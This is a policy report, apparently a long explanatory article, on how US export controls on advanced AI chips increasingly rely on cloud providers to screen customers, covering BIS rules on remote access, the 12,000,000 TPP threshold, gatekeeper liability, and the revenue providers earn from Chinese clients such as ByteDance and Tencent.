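# Cloud providers as private enforcers of export controls, and their conflicts of interest

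## Background: chip export controls, rented computing and enforcement by private firms

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods and technologies may leave a country and who may receive them. Since 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, chiefly to keep those chips out of China. But a company in China can still use these chips by renting time on them from a cloud provider, which sells access to computing power in its data centers over a network. US officials cannot watch every data center that houses American chips, so they increasingly expect cloud providers to identify their customers and turn some away, even though the providers depend on customers for revenue.

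### Why the United States restricts AI chips

Most American exports need no government permission. The chip controls are part of the law on dual-use items, which have both commercial uses and uses in the military or in the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The rules for these items are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR and decides on applications for licences, which permit exports that would otherwise be illegal. According to BIS, relatively few dual-use exports need a licence. Whether one is required depends on the item's technical characteristics, the country of destination, the end user and the end use, so a chip that can be exported freely to one buyer may need a licence for another.

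*U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, describes two aims behind the chip controls. The first is to deny advanced computing to China's armed forces. Sales to civilian firms are hard to separate from sales to the military because the Chinese government pursues a policy of military-civil fusion, which seeks to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military use. The second aim is to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's development of rival capabilities. A blacklist of military buyers might be enough if the first aim were the only one, but the second extends the controls to ordinary commercial customers, the ones a cloud provider most wants.

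The controls started out as something close to a blacklist. From 2018 the first Trump administration relied mostly on adding Chinese firms such as Huawei to the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS can still approve exports to listed firms. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly licensed exports worth more than $100 billion to Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service. Firms can also get around a list of names by reorganising. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers.

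In October 2022 BIS began to control advanced chips by their performance, regardless of who in China was buying them. The chip designer Nvidia responded with two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later BIS extended the controls to these models, in part by using total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power. Nvidia then designed the H20. Not every change has tightened the rules. The law firm Fenwick notes that a January 2026 rule allowed BIS to consider, case by case, applications to sell China more powerful chips, of the class of Nvidia's H200, though sellers still need a licence.

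These controls depend on exporters, who must work out how the EAR classify their product, ask who is buying it and why, and apply for a licence when one is required. The Bureau of Industry and Security's undated *BIS guiding principles* state that effective export control "necessarily depends upon the private sector" understanding the rules and seeking to carry them out voluntarily. Many of the EAR's prohibitions apply only if the exporter had "knowledge", which covers both actual knowledge and awareness that something is highly probable. The Congressional Research Service observes that this standard limits firms' liability for the end use of what they sell, even though BIS guidance obliges them to look into warning signs.

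### Using a chip without owning it

The most capable AI models run in data centers with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Developers often rent this computing power because few can pay for such a data center up front and large operators run them more cheaply (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Newer firms that rent out mainly AI chips are called neoclouds. The customer sends programs and data over the network, and the provider runs them on its chips, returns the results and charges for the time. Using chips in a data center without possessing them is called remote access. The custodian, the company that physically holds and operates the chips, may be on a different continent from the customer.

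Officials wrote the chip controls for things that cross borders, and for several years remote access fell largely outside them. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported in 2023 that BIS regarded cloud computing as a service, while the EAR covered goods, software and technology. A Chinese cloud company could buy controlled chips for a data center in Virginia, because the chips never left the United States. CSET's researchers found one possible legal basis for restricting remote access, the power to limit what American persons do in support of certain foreign activities. But it would have covered only providers that knew whom they were serving, and providers had no duty to find out who their customers were or where they were located. In January 2025, BIS issued a rule that would have limited Chinese firms' use of foreign data centers, but four months later it announced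 that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule on remote access took effect in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Heim and Egan (2023) argued in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS, that a government has more control over a chip that an American company rents out than over one that it sells. The comparison below follows theirs.

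| What officials may want to control | A chip sold abroad | Computing power rented from a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The first destination only | The provider can block customers by place or jurisdiction, if it checks them well enough |
| User | The first buyer only | The provider can keep verifying who the customer is and refuse anyone who fails |
| Use | No control after the sale | The provider sees how much computing a customer uses, a sign of the project's scale |
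| Later changes | No control after export | The provider can restrict or stop the service at any time |

A customs officer sees a shipment once, with papers that state its destination. A cloud provider deals with its customer throughout the contract, measures the customer's usage for billing, and can end the service without having to recover hardware from abroad.

Heim and colleagues judge that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough to show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used. But a provider cannot tell what data the model was trained on without access to the customer's code and data, and a military project may look much like a commercial one from outside. Cutting off a customer also does not take back a model that has finished training, since the customer may already have downloaded it as a file.

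Based on their comparison, Heim and Egan advised against barring all Chinese customers from large-scale rented computing, since a general ban might push those customers towards less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own supply. They instead proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which would require providers to identify their largest users, and a ban on serving firms on the Entity List above a set amount of computing. The government could tighten the restrictions later if the danger grew. This position is reasonable, but the provider holds all the controls in the right-hand column of the table, so BIS gains the precision that Heim and Egan describe only if the provider checks carefully and acts on what it finds.

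### Gatekeepers

Lawyers have thought about this kind of arrangement for decades. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither commit nor chiefly benefit from, but might be able to prevent. He concentrated on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, and called their liability gatekeeper liability. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. A listed company cannot issue its annual report without an accountant's signature, so an accountant who refuses to sign can stop a false report. Unlike a whistleblower, who exposes wrongdoing to somebody else, a gatekeeper can disrupt it by refusing to cooperate.

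Kraakman treated gatekeeper liability as a supplement to punishing wrongdoers, with costs and practical difficulties like those of any other means of enforcement. It makes sense only when wrongdoers are hard to deter directly, since otherwise the state could just punish them. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect and prevent the misconduct at an acceptable cost.

Rented AI chips meet the condition about deterrence fairly well, because a Chinese firm that hides its identity to rent controlled chips may have no staff or assets within reach of an American court. BIS has had trouble inspecting even those buyers in China that hold licences. It is less clear that providers can detect such firms. Providers can accurately measure how much computing a customer uses, but this doesn't show who really owns the customer. A firm can hide by renting through a subsidiary or a middleman, and it can split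 its work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole.

A provider can cut off a customer within minutes, but this prevents little if a competitor accepts the customer the next day. The duty therefore has to cover enough of the market that a refused customer cannot find a comparable service elsewhere. Providers have to pay compliance staff, and honest customers face delays, lose some privacy and are sometimes wrongly refused.

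*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets a stricter test. It argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, together with the direct liability of firms and individuals, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, and that policymakers can rarely establish this. The objection has less force for chips than for corporate fraud, because prosecutors can usually reach a company and its managers, while direct liability is weak against a hidden foreign customer. But BIS has another alternative to relying on cloud providers. It could refuse more licences for the chips themselves, before they reach a data center that might serve the wrong people, though this would mean lost sales and friction with allied governments.

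Kraakman's accountants and lawyers have a peripheral role in the businesses they check. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes a newer practice in which American regulators require the largest companies in the economy to check other businesses. Under public mandates, Facebook monitors the privacy safeguards of app developers, Citibank audits call centers for deceptive sales practices, and Exxon reviews the environmental standards of offshore oil platforms. Van Loo calls such a company an enforcer-firm. Its contracts give it the right to inspect the other business, and it must pressure or punish that business if it finds a violation.

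Van Loo sees some promise in this model because regulators already supervise these companies and need not learn to oversee a new class of inspectors. But he warns that a badly designed scheme would create a large area of unaccountable power, since a company can drop a business partner with few of the public procedures that bind an agency. He does not endorse the model, which he considers too new and too little studied for firm conclusions.

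He argues that enforcer-firms might succeed because they are usually customers of the firms they police. Citibank is the call center's customer, and a call center that loses Citibank may be ruined. An outside auditor, by contrast, is paid by the firm it audits. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor to certify its privacy practices. The auditor could refuse to certify, but Facebook could take its business elsewhere, and the threat of losing a client weakens an auditor's independence.

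A cloud provider fits only half of this description. Like Van Loo's companies, the hyperscalers are large, well known to regulators, and in control of something other businesses badly need. But the firms they must screen are their paying customers, so a cloud provider is closer to Facebook's auditor than to Citibank. How much this weakens the provider's position will depend on demand, since turning away a customer costs little when AI chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting, but a great deal when racks stand idle. A provider may also have more power than some of its partners, such as a smaller data-center operator from which it leases capacity.

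### The conflict of interest

A cloud provider's conflict of interest comes entirely from bearing the cost of refusing a customer while the public gets the benefit. It exists even when everyone acts in good faith. A provider that turns away a suspicious customer loses the income from the contract and has already paid for the investigation. The refusal adds slightly to national security, but the provider benefits from that no more than its competitors or anyone else.

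Suppose a contract would earn a cloud provider $10 million in profit, but there is a one-in-five chance that the customer is a front for a firm on the Entity List. Serving such a firm would do $200 million of harm to American security. The expected harm is then $40 million, four times the profit, so the public would want the provider to refuse. But a provider that considers only its own finances will weigh the $10 million against what it expects to lose by being caught. If it expects neither a penalty nor damage to its reputation, it will take the contract.

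Nobody can estimate the harm with much confidence, and people who disagree about the controls also disagree about its size. Some critics argue that the restrictions spur China to develop its own chips and that selling to Chinese firms would keep them reliant on American suppliers. If these critics are right, many refusals benefit the public less than officials suppose. Providers would still have a conflict of interest, because they are certain to lose from a refusal and receive almost none of any benefit.

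Banks have had the same conflict of interest for decades. Like cloud providers, and unlike most of Van Loo's enforcer-firms, they earn their money from the customers they have to check. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws against money laundering require American banks to keep records that investigators can use, verify their customers' identities, and file suspicious activity reports with the government when they suspect a crime. International standards put similar duties on financial institutions elsewhere. Heim and Egan modelled their know-your-customer scheme for computing on the financial one. Heim and colleagues also cite banks' duties as a precedent, alongside those of airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and in some cases deny them boarding.

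## What US rules require of cloud providers

Congress wrote statutes that require American banks to check their customers, but cloud providers have no equivalent. Their duties come from rules about moving chips, which BIS has gradually extended to people who use the chips remotely. The most important of these rules, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a licence for chips in a foreign data center that supplies a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Providers must largely work out for themselves how to identify those companies.

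### Early opinions and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply. BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains the reasoning. BIS had long counted shipping hardware abroad as an export, as well as transferring software code, including by offering it for download. But a foreign customer who only ran software on an American server, and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, was not receiving an export. A data center in Malaysia therefore needed no permission to rent out the use of controlled chips to a company in Shanghai.

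BIS tried another way to regulate providers in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. A file of weights can cross a border, so exporting it could need a licence even if renting the chips that produced it did not.

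The rule came with a red flag for cloud providers, meaning a circumstance that should make a firm suspicious. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that BIS saw a risk that a provider would aid and abet a violation of the EAR. Providers were to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if the export needed one. Companies had until mid-May, 120 days after publication, to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, so providers never had to ask. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights.

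### Guidance and licence conditions before November 2026

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 13, 2025) set out how existing law might already apply to rented chips. It relies on "catch-all" controls, which require a licence because of how an item will be used. A chip seller might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another country in Country Group D:5. A provider that already held chips might need one before starting to use them for such training. Americans might need one to give such training any support, under the power over "US persons" that CSET had identified in 2023.

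In each case, the firm also had to know that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese retailer's customer-service model would not meet this condition, and a provider would rarely learn that a customer's model did. BIS also warned that it could put a foreign provider on the Entity List for training models that might support such uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". This could be worse than a fine for a foreign neocloud, because it would cut off the supply of American chips.

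The guidance also puts providers under pressure from their own suppliers. BIS tells chip sellers to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. It suggests that sellers obtain a signed statement that the provider is not offering chips for training models on behalf of companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and a promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers. It also advises extra scrutiny of data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. BIS calls it best practice for suppliers to visit a data center or send independent auditors. These visits confirm that the site exists and can run the servers, but the seller has little more than the provider's word on who the users are.

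Screening became a condition of a licence in January 2026, when BIS began to consider sales of chips such as the H200 to China case by case. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the American applicant must obtain and submit a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures, which must prevent military users and firms on the Entity List from accessing the chips remotely. The applicant must also list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus and Venezuela. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

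The same rule requires an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to confirm the chips' performance before every shipment, but it does not require any outsider to confirm that the buyer screens its users. BIS says that it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the application by whatever methods it sees fit. But it has struggled to inspect licensed buyers in China, so it relies heavily on the Chinese company's own account of its screening.

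The January rule kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, but some exporters were unsure whether those sales needed a licence. BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it into a new worldwide licensing system, which BIS then declined to enforce. On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that sales to a company need a licence if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself is located. Genuine data-center operators that otherwise followed the EAR could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice.

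By the summer of 2026, US rules restricted who could own a chip far more tightly than who could use it. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore could not buy a rack of H200s without a licence that BIS would probably refuse, but it could still rent the same rack from a Singaporean company.

### Who needs a licence now

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments and considers changes. (Its text speaks of "super intelligence" where earlier rules spoke of artificial intelligence, because of a presidential order on terminology.) It adds a new section to the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24, which requires a licence when three conditions hold:

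- A firm exports controlled AI chips or servers, reexports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- It knows that a data center will use them to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP of computing power.
- That computing power is for companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau.

Customers in this last category are called "restricted customers" below. The most important are Chinese, but Country Group D:5 also includes Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies if a provider rents to a middleman that it knows will serve a restricted customer.

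BIS still holds that computing power is a service, but it has worked around that position by using the EAR's broad definition of a transfer, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user even if nobody moves the item. Suppose a Malaysian data center imports 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later agrees to rent 800 of them to the subsidiary of a Chinese firm. The chips stay in their racks, but BIS treats the new use as a transfer, and the operator needs a licence before it provides the service. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original export, so buying chips second-hand does not avoid the requirement. Wiley concludes that the rule materially narrows the old carve-out for cloud services but does not entirely overturn it.

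The surviving part of the carve-out includes data centers inside the United States. The rule's stated purpose is to control computing power in foreign data centers, and a provider that rents out chips in Virginia neither exports them nor transfers them within a foreign country. The catch-all controls on support by Americans still apply there, but only if the provider knows of a military-intelligence or weapons use. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give BIS more direct authority over remote access.

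The rule also removes an allowance that foreign manufacturers often rely on. The EAR ordinarily do not cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. According to Morrison Foerster, a firm that knows of a prohibited data-center use can no longer rely on this allowance, so building American chips into a foreign server does not exempt them from the control.

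BIS will review applications under the new section case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, so such a subsidiary may have a better chance of lawfully renting a large cluster than of buying one.

### The threshold in chips

TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the AI Diffusion Rule's national quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to about 15,800 each.

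Aggregate TPP is a simple sum. The text of the EAR that CustomsMobile reproduced in August 2026 tells licence applicants to add up the TPP of each chip. The threshold for H100s is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 of the eight-chip servers in which Nvidia commonly sells them. For newer chips the number is lower. The most powerful chip that qualifies for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule has a TPP just under 21,000, and about 572 of those would reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second. Its TPP is about 36,000, so a data center reaches the threshold with about 333 of them.

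This is a small installation by industry standards. Ninety-five H100 servers draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the level at which the 2025 guidance called for extra scrutiny. The limit will cover many commercial contracts unrelated to frontier models. A higher limit would have spared providers some work, but it would also have let a customer assemble a useful training cluster without any review.

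TPP measures how fast chips can work, regardless of how long a customer uses them. A restricted customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, at about 11 million TPP, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it, at 12.6 million, despite using far less computation. Providers bill by time, so the size of a customer's bill is a poor guide to whether the provider needs a licence.

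BIS counts linked data centers as one, so splitting an order among them does not keep it under the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. Four linked sites that each give a Chinese customer 200 H100s together exceed the threshold. Hyperscalers design their networks to share work this way, and the law firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

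A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated neoclouds, keeping each rental below the limit. This would suit a company that wanted to run trained models or many small experiments, but it would work badly for one large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange data.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a provider's restricted customers together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each company, a data center could serve twenty Chinese customers with 700 H100s apiece without a licence, but if it applies to the total, two such customers would exceed it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for the industry to comment on. Meanwhile, a cautious provider will count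 all its restricted customers together, since counting them separately could lead to a violation.

### Existing services and recommender systems

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to restricted customers when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or "face future export restrictions". An operator that waits until February to apply will probably not get the licence in time. Even without a fine, the threat is serious for an operator that needs more American chips to grow.

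BIS's rule also makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, but an operator that applies for a licence must tell BIS about the customer it has been serving. This may discourage some of the disclosures the deadline is supposed to produce.

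Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online retailers and social media companies show their users, do not need a licence. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company can train a recommender system and a general-purpose language model on the same chips, and the provider can rarely tell from usage records alone which one the company is building. A Chinese social media company that also develops language models could say that a whole cluster serves its recommendations. The provider would have a good commercial reason to accept this, since it would remove the need for a licence.

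### The five countries and the exemption for American companies

The November rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement depends on the destination, so a Malaysian company that wants 100 chips for Malaysian hospitals needs a licensed seller even if its customers are innocent and it is far below the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Officials may add more countries to the list. BIS says it will also watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export controls on those countries.

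Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as are foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore equip data centers in Malaysia without asking permission for each shipment, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. American neoclouds benefit too, since the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered and not on its size. The security argument for the distinction is that US authorities can more easily demand records from an American parent and punish it, and that such a company has more to lose from a violation. But US authorities learn little about who uses a data center in Malaysia from the fact that its operator has an American headquarters.

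BIS requires reports in return for the exemption, but its summary refers only to "certain reporting requirements". Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must do the reporting. This will often be a chip or server seller, which knows what it shipped but may know little about the eventual users. A hyperscaler that sends servers from its American business to its own foreign data center is both exporter and recipient, so it reports on itself. How much BIS learns will depend on what the reports must cover. A record of chips and addresses would help officials find missing hardware, but they would need information on remote users to see whom the chips serve.

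The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement. An American company's Malaysian data center still needs a licence under section 744.24 if it provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted customers. But the company does not go through the review that a foreign competitor faces before receiving the chips, so enforcement depends more on the company's own screening.

### What counts as knowledge

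The licence requirement in section 744.24 depends on what the firm knows at the time of the transaction. The EAR's definition of knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning the facts. A firm can therefore be found to have knowledge that its managers deny, though failing to discover what a more diligent firm would have found does not necessarily count as knowledge.

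Suppose that a company registered in Singapore in 2024 wants to rent 800 H100s:

- It refuses to name its parent company, and the provider signs the contract anyway. BIS listed this refusal as a red flag in its 2025 guidance, so it could argue that the provider disregarded a high probability that the parent was Chinese.
- The provider's managers tell the sales staff not to ask about ownership. This is what BIS calls self-blinding, and it counts against the provider even though nobody there ever learned the truth.
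- The company produces convincing forged papers that show an Indonesian parent. A provider that checked them carefully and found nothing wrong probably lacks knowledge, so it has not broken the rule although a Chinese firm now has the chips.

The last case shows the limit of the standard. Providers are not liable every time a customer deceives them, and it would be hard to run a cloud business if they were. But the customers who most worry officials are also the most likely to prepare convincing documents.

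The EAR have traditionally let exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless a red flag appears or a specific rule requires more. The November rule seems to require more. BIS states that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. A provider that accepts a customer's unsupported word about its owners would now have difficulty claiming to have done what BIS expects. It is less clear what happens to a provider that checks nobody but turns out to have no restricted customers. The licence requirement would not apply to it, and BIS's introduction to the rule presents due diligence as part of complying with that requirement.

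The 2025 guidance restates the rule that firms may not proceed with a transaction once they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A provider that discovers four months into a contract that a customer has a Chinese parent company would run a serious legal risk by continuing the service without a licence. This makes a provider more exposed than a chip seller, whose part in the transaction usually ends with delivery.

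### Explicit duties and those a provider must infer

The rules are precise about when a provider needs permission and vague about how it should find out. The comparison below separates the two.

| Matter | What BIS states | What the provider must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to look for | Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are in a D:5 country or Macau | How to treat a customer with a large Chinese shareholder but a parent elsewhere |
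| How to check | Robust due diligence on direct and indirect ownership and control | Which documents to demand, whether to verify them independently and how often to repeat the check |
| How much computing power | A licence above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, counting linked data centers together | How to recognise several accounts that belong to one customer |
| What the customer is doing | No licence for commercial recommender systems | What evidence of this use is enough |
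| When suspicion arises | No self-blinding, and no proceeding with a known violation | How much suspicion amounts to awareness of a high probability |

These gaps matter when a customer is partly Chinese-owned. A Singaporean company with a 40 percent Chinese shareholder may not be a restricted customer, because its headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China. But BIS expects the provider to investigate the shareholding, and the provider must then judge whether the shareholder actually controls the company. The provider can accept the contract and risk a violation, or refuse a customer that the law may allow it to serve.

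Some flexibility is sensible, because a neocloud with twenty large customers can interview each of them, while a hyperscaler with millions of accounts has to automate most of its checks. But the vagueness lets a provider choose a cheap procedure and call it robust. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for American cloud providers that would have specified more of the method. Banks have a general duty to report suspicious transactions, whereas the November rule requires reporting only as a condition of one exemption.

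BIS may still fill some of these gaps. It is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and had apparently not amended the rule by December 3, 2026, when *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) described the controls to compliance officers. The comment period closes 29 days before the deadline for existing services, so operators will probably have to prepare their applications, or end their contracts with Chinese customers, before they learn how BIS intends to count the chips.

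## What providers earn from the customers and partners they must police

An operator choosing between applying for a licence and dropping its Chinese customers will look first at how much those customers pay. Chinese customers probably account for a small share of revenue at the largest American providers, but the providers do not publish the figure. At some operators in Southeast Asia, a single Chinese company may bring in most of the revenue. Providers also depend on local partners that build their data centers and help them deal with governments, and a partner can be harder to give up than any customer.

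### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. Tan expects much of this computing power to serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it under five- to seven-year contracts, but gives no exact share.

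The best-known of these customers is ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle inside the United States, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar arrangement with other providers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast about the AI Diffusion Rule, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Neither source gave a figure for the revenue from this business. A listed American company must disclose when a single customer supplies 10 percent or more of its revenue, but ByteDance could pay Oracle more than a billion dollars a year and still fall below that threshold.

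In November 2026 Oracle gave up a five-year, $7 billion deal to rent about 100,000 advanced chips in Southeast Asia to the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026), which follows a Financial Times report. The deal would have brought in $1.4 billion a year, or about $14,000 per chip. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reported that the companies had signed a contract a few weeks earlier, but EconoTimes' *Oracle Drops Proposed $7 Billion Tencent AI Chip Lease After U.S. Concerns* (2026) describes only a proposal. The difference matters because a company usually has more to lose by breaking a signed contract than by leaving a negotiation.

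Smaller providers have made deals of this kind too. Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. In March 2026, The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* described a $2.5 billion plan by ByteDance to use the neocloud Aolani Cloud. Aolani told Reuters that it complied with export controls and that ByteDance would be one of many customers. But Engadget's *ByteDance will reportedly buy NVIDIA's latest AI chips* reports that Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware. The ByteDance plan was 25 times as large, so Aolani would need many other customers before it could easily do without ByteDance.

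Chinese universities and laboratories are at the other end of the scale. In 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents on public Chinese databases and found at least 11 state-linked bodies seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI* carries the full investigation. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider, though they went through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University used a company called Yunda Technology to obtain an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, for which it spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). Zhejiang Lab, a research institute building its own language model, planned to spend 184,000 yuan on AWS but told Reuters that it had not gone ahead.

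In a much larger tender, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the 4,000 chips would total about 20 million, well above today's threshold of 12 million. A computing center in Hefei won the tender, but Reuters could not find out which cloud provider was involved. BIS added the university to the Entity List two months after the tender, in part for acquiring quantum computing technology that could help China's military.

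None of these rentals broke US rules as lawyers and officials generally understood them at the time, according to the Reuters report, The Information and Tan. BIS now disputes this for some earlier projects abroad. The table shows how the November 2026 rule would treat the main examples.

| Rental | Reported size | Under the November 2026 rule | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance from Oracle, in the US | No figure | Not covered, because the chips are in the US | Price, number of chips, length |
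| Shenzhen University from AWS, through Yunda | About $28,000 | Probably far below the threshold | Purpose, location of the chips |
| Tencent from a Japanese provider | $1.2 billion for 15,000 B200s | Needs a licence, at about 45 times the threshold | The provider's profit |
| ByteDance from Aolani, in Malaysia | Plan worth $2.5 billion for 36,000 B200s | Needs a licence, at about 108 times the threshold | What ByteDance pays in rent |
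| Tencent from Oracle, in Southeast Asia | $7 billion for about 100,000 chips | Would have needed a licence | The terms on which the deal ended |

### What a refusal costs the provider

The value of a contract overstates what a provider loses by turning it down, since the provider also avoids the cost of serving the customer. At Oracle's reported price, 1,000 chips would bring in $14 million a year. If a fifth of that were profit, a provider that refused the customer before buying any chips would give up $2.8 million a year. If it discovered that the customer was a front for a Chinese company only after buying the chips and signing the contract, it would still have to pay for the chips, the building and the loans, so it would lose most of the $14 million for every year the chips stood idle. If it needed three months to find another customer, it would lose up to $3.5 million.

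Providers have the least to lose from checking a customer carefully before they build capacity for it. But they learn the most about a customer after it has used the service for months, when they have a strong financial reason not to look too closely. Reservations of five to seven years strengthen that reason, because the provider may have sized a whole data center for one tenant.

The cost of refusing a customer also depends on who else wants the chips. In October 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the company was turning away customers who wanted raw chips for training because so many others wanted to run finished models. A provider in that position can refuse a doubtful customer at almost no cost. Microsoft Cloud, a broad category that includes online software, took in $38.9 billion that quarter. The Tencent deal would have added less than 1 percent to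 Microsoft Cloud's revenue at its 2024 level.

Oracle can less easily afford to turn customers away than Microsoft or Amazon. Its cloud business was about a tenth the size of either rival's in 2022, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and it has since spent heavily to catch up. Scott (2026) reports in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Faces China Chip Rule* that Oracle's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $11.8 billion in fiscal 2024 to minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle therefore needs customers for the capacity it is building. Even so, Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Walked Away From a $7 Billion Tencent AI Deal*, calls the lost contract a rounding error beside Oracle's backlog of signed business and sees more danger in another of its China-linked relationships.

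### Microsoft and G42

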